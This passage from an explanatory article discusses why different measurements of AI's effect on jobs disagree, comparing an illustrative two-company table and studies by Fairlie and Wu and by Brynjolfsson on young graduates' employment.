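| Support staff | 80 | 72 | −10 |
| Support staff under 26 | 40 | 32 | −20 |

Four observers could measure these two companies accurately and report different results. An ECB interviewer would find that the AI user was growing and the non-user was shrinking. An economist studying occupations would find that support jobs were disappearing, and one with payroll records would find that only young workers were affected. Challenger's firm would attribute two layoffs to AI, both at the company that doesn't use it, and would count none of the six jobs that AI did replace.

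Differences in what researchers measure do not explain every disagreement, though. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to look for the effect on young people. They chose the summer of 2026 because AI was by then widely used at work and many new graduates were looking for jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The findings did not change when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

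Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured employment in particular occupations, not unemployment, so some graduates may have found work elsewhere. A young person who would have become a programmer in 2021 may now be a teacher. But the two studies cover many of the same people at almost the same time, and national surveys also show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Either ADP's customers are unusual, which would mean that the 19% overstates the problem, or young people are finding other jobs quickly enough to keep unemployment down, which would mean that they are affected mainly in which jobs they get.
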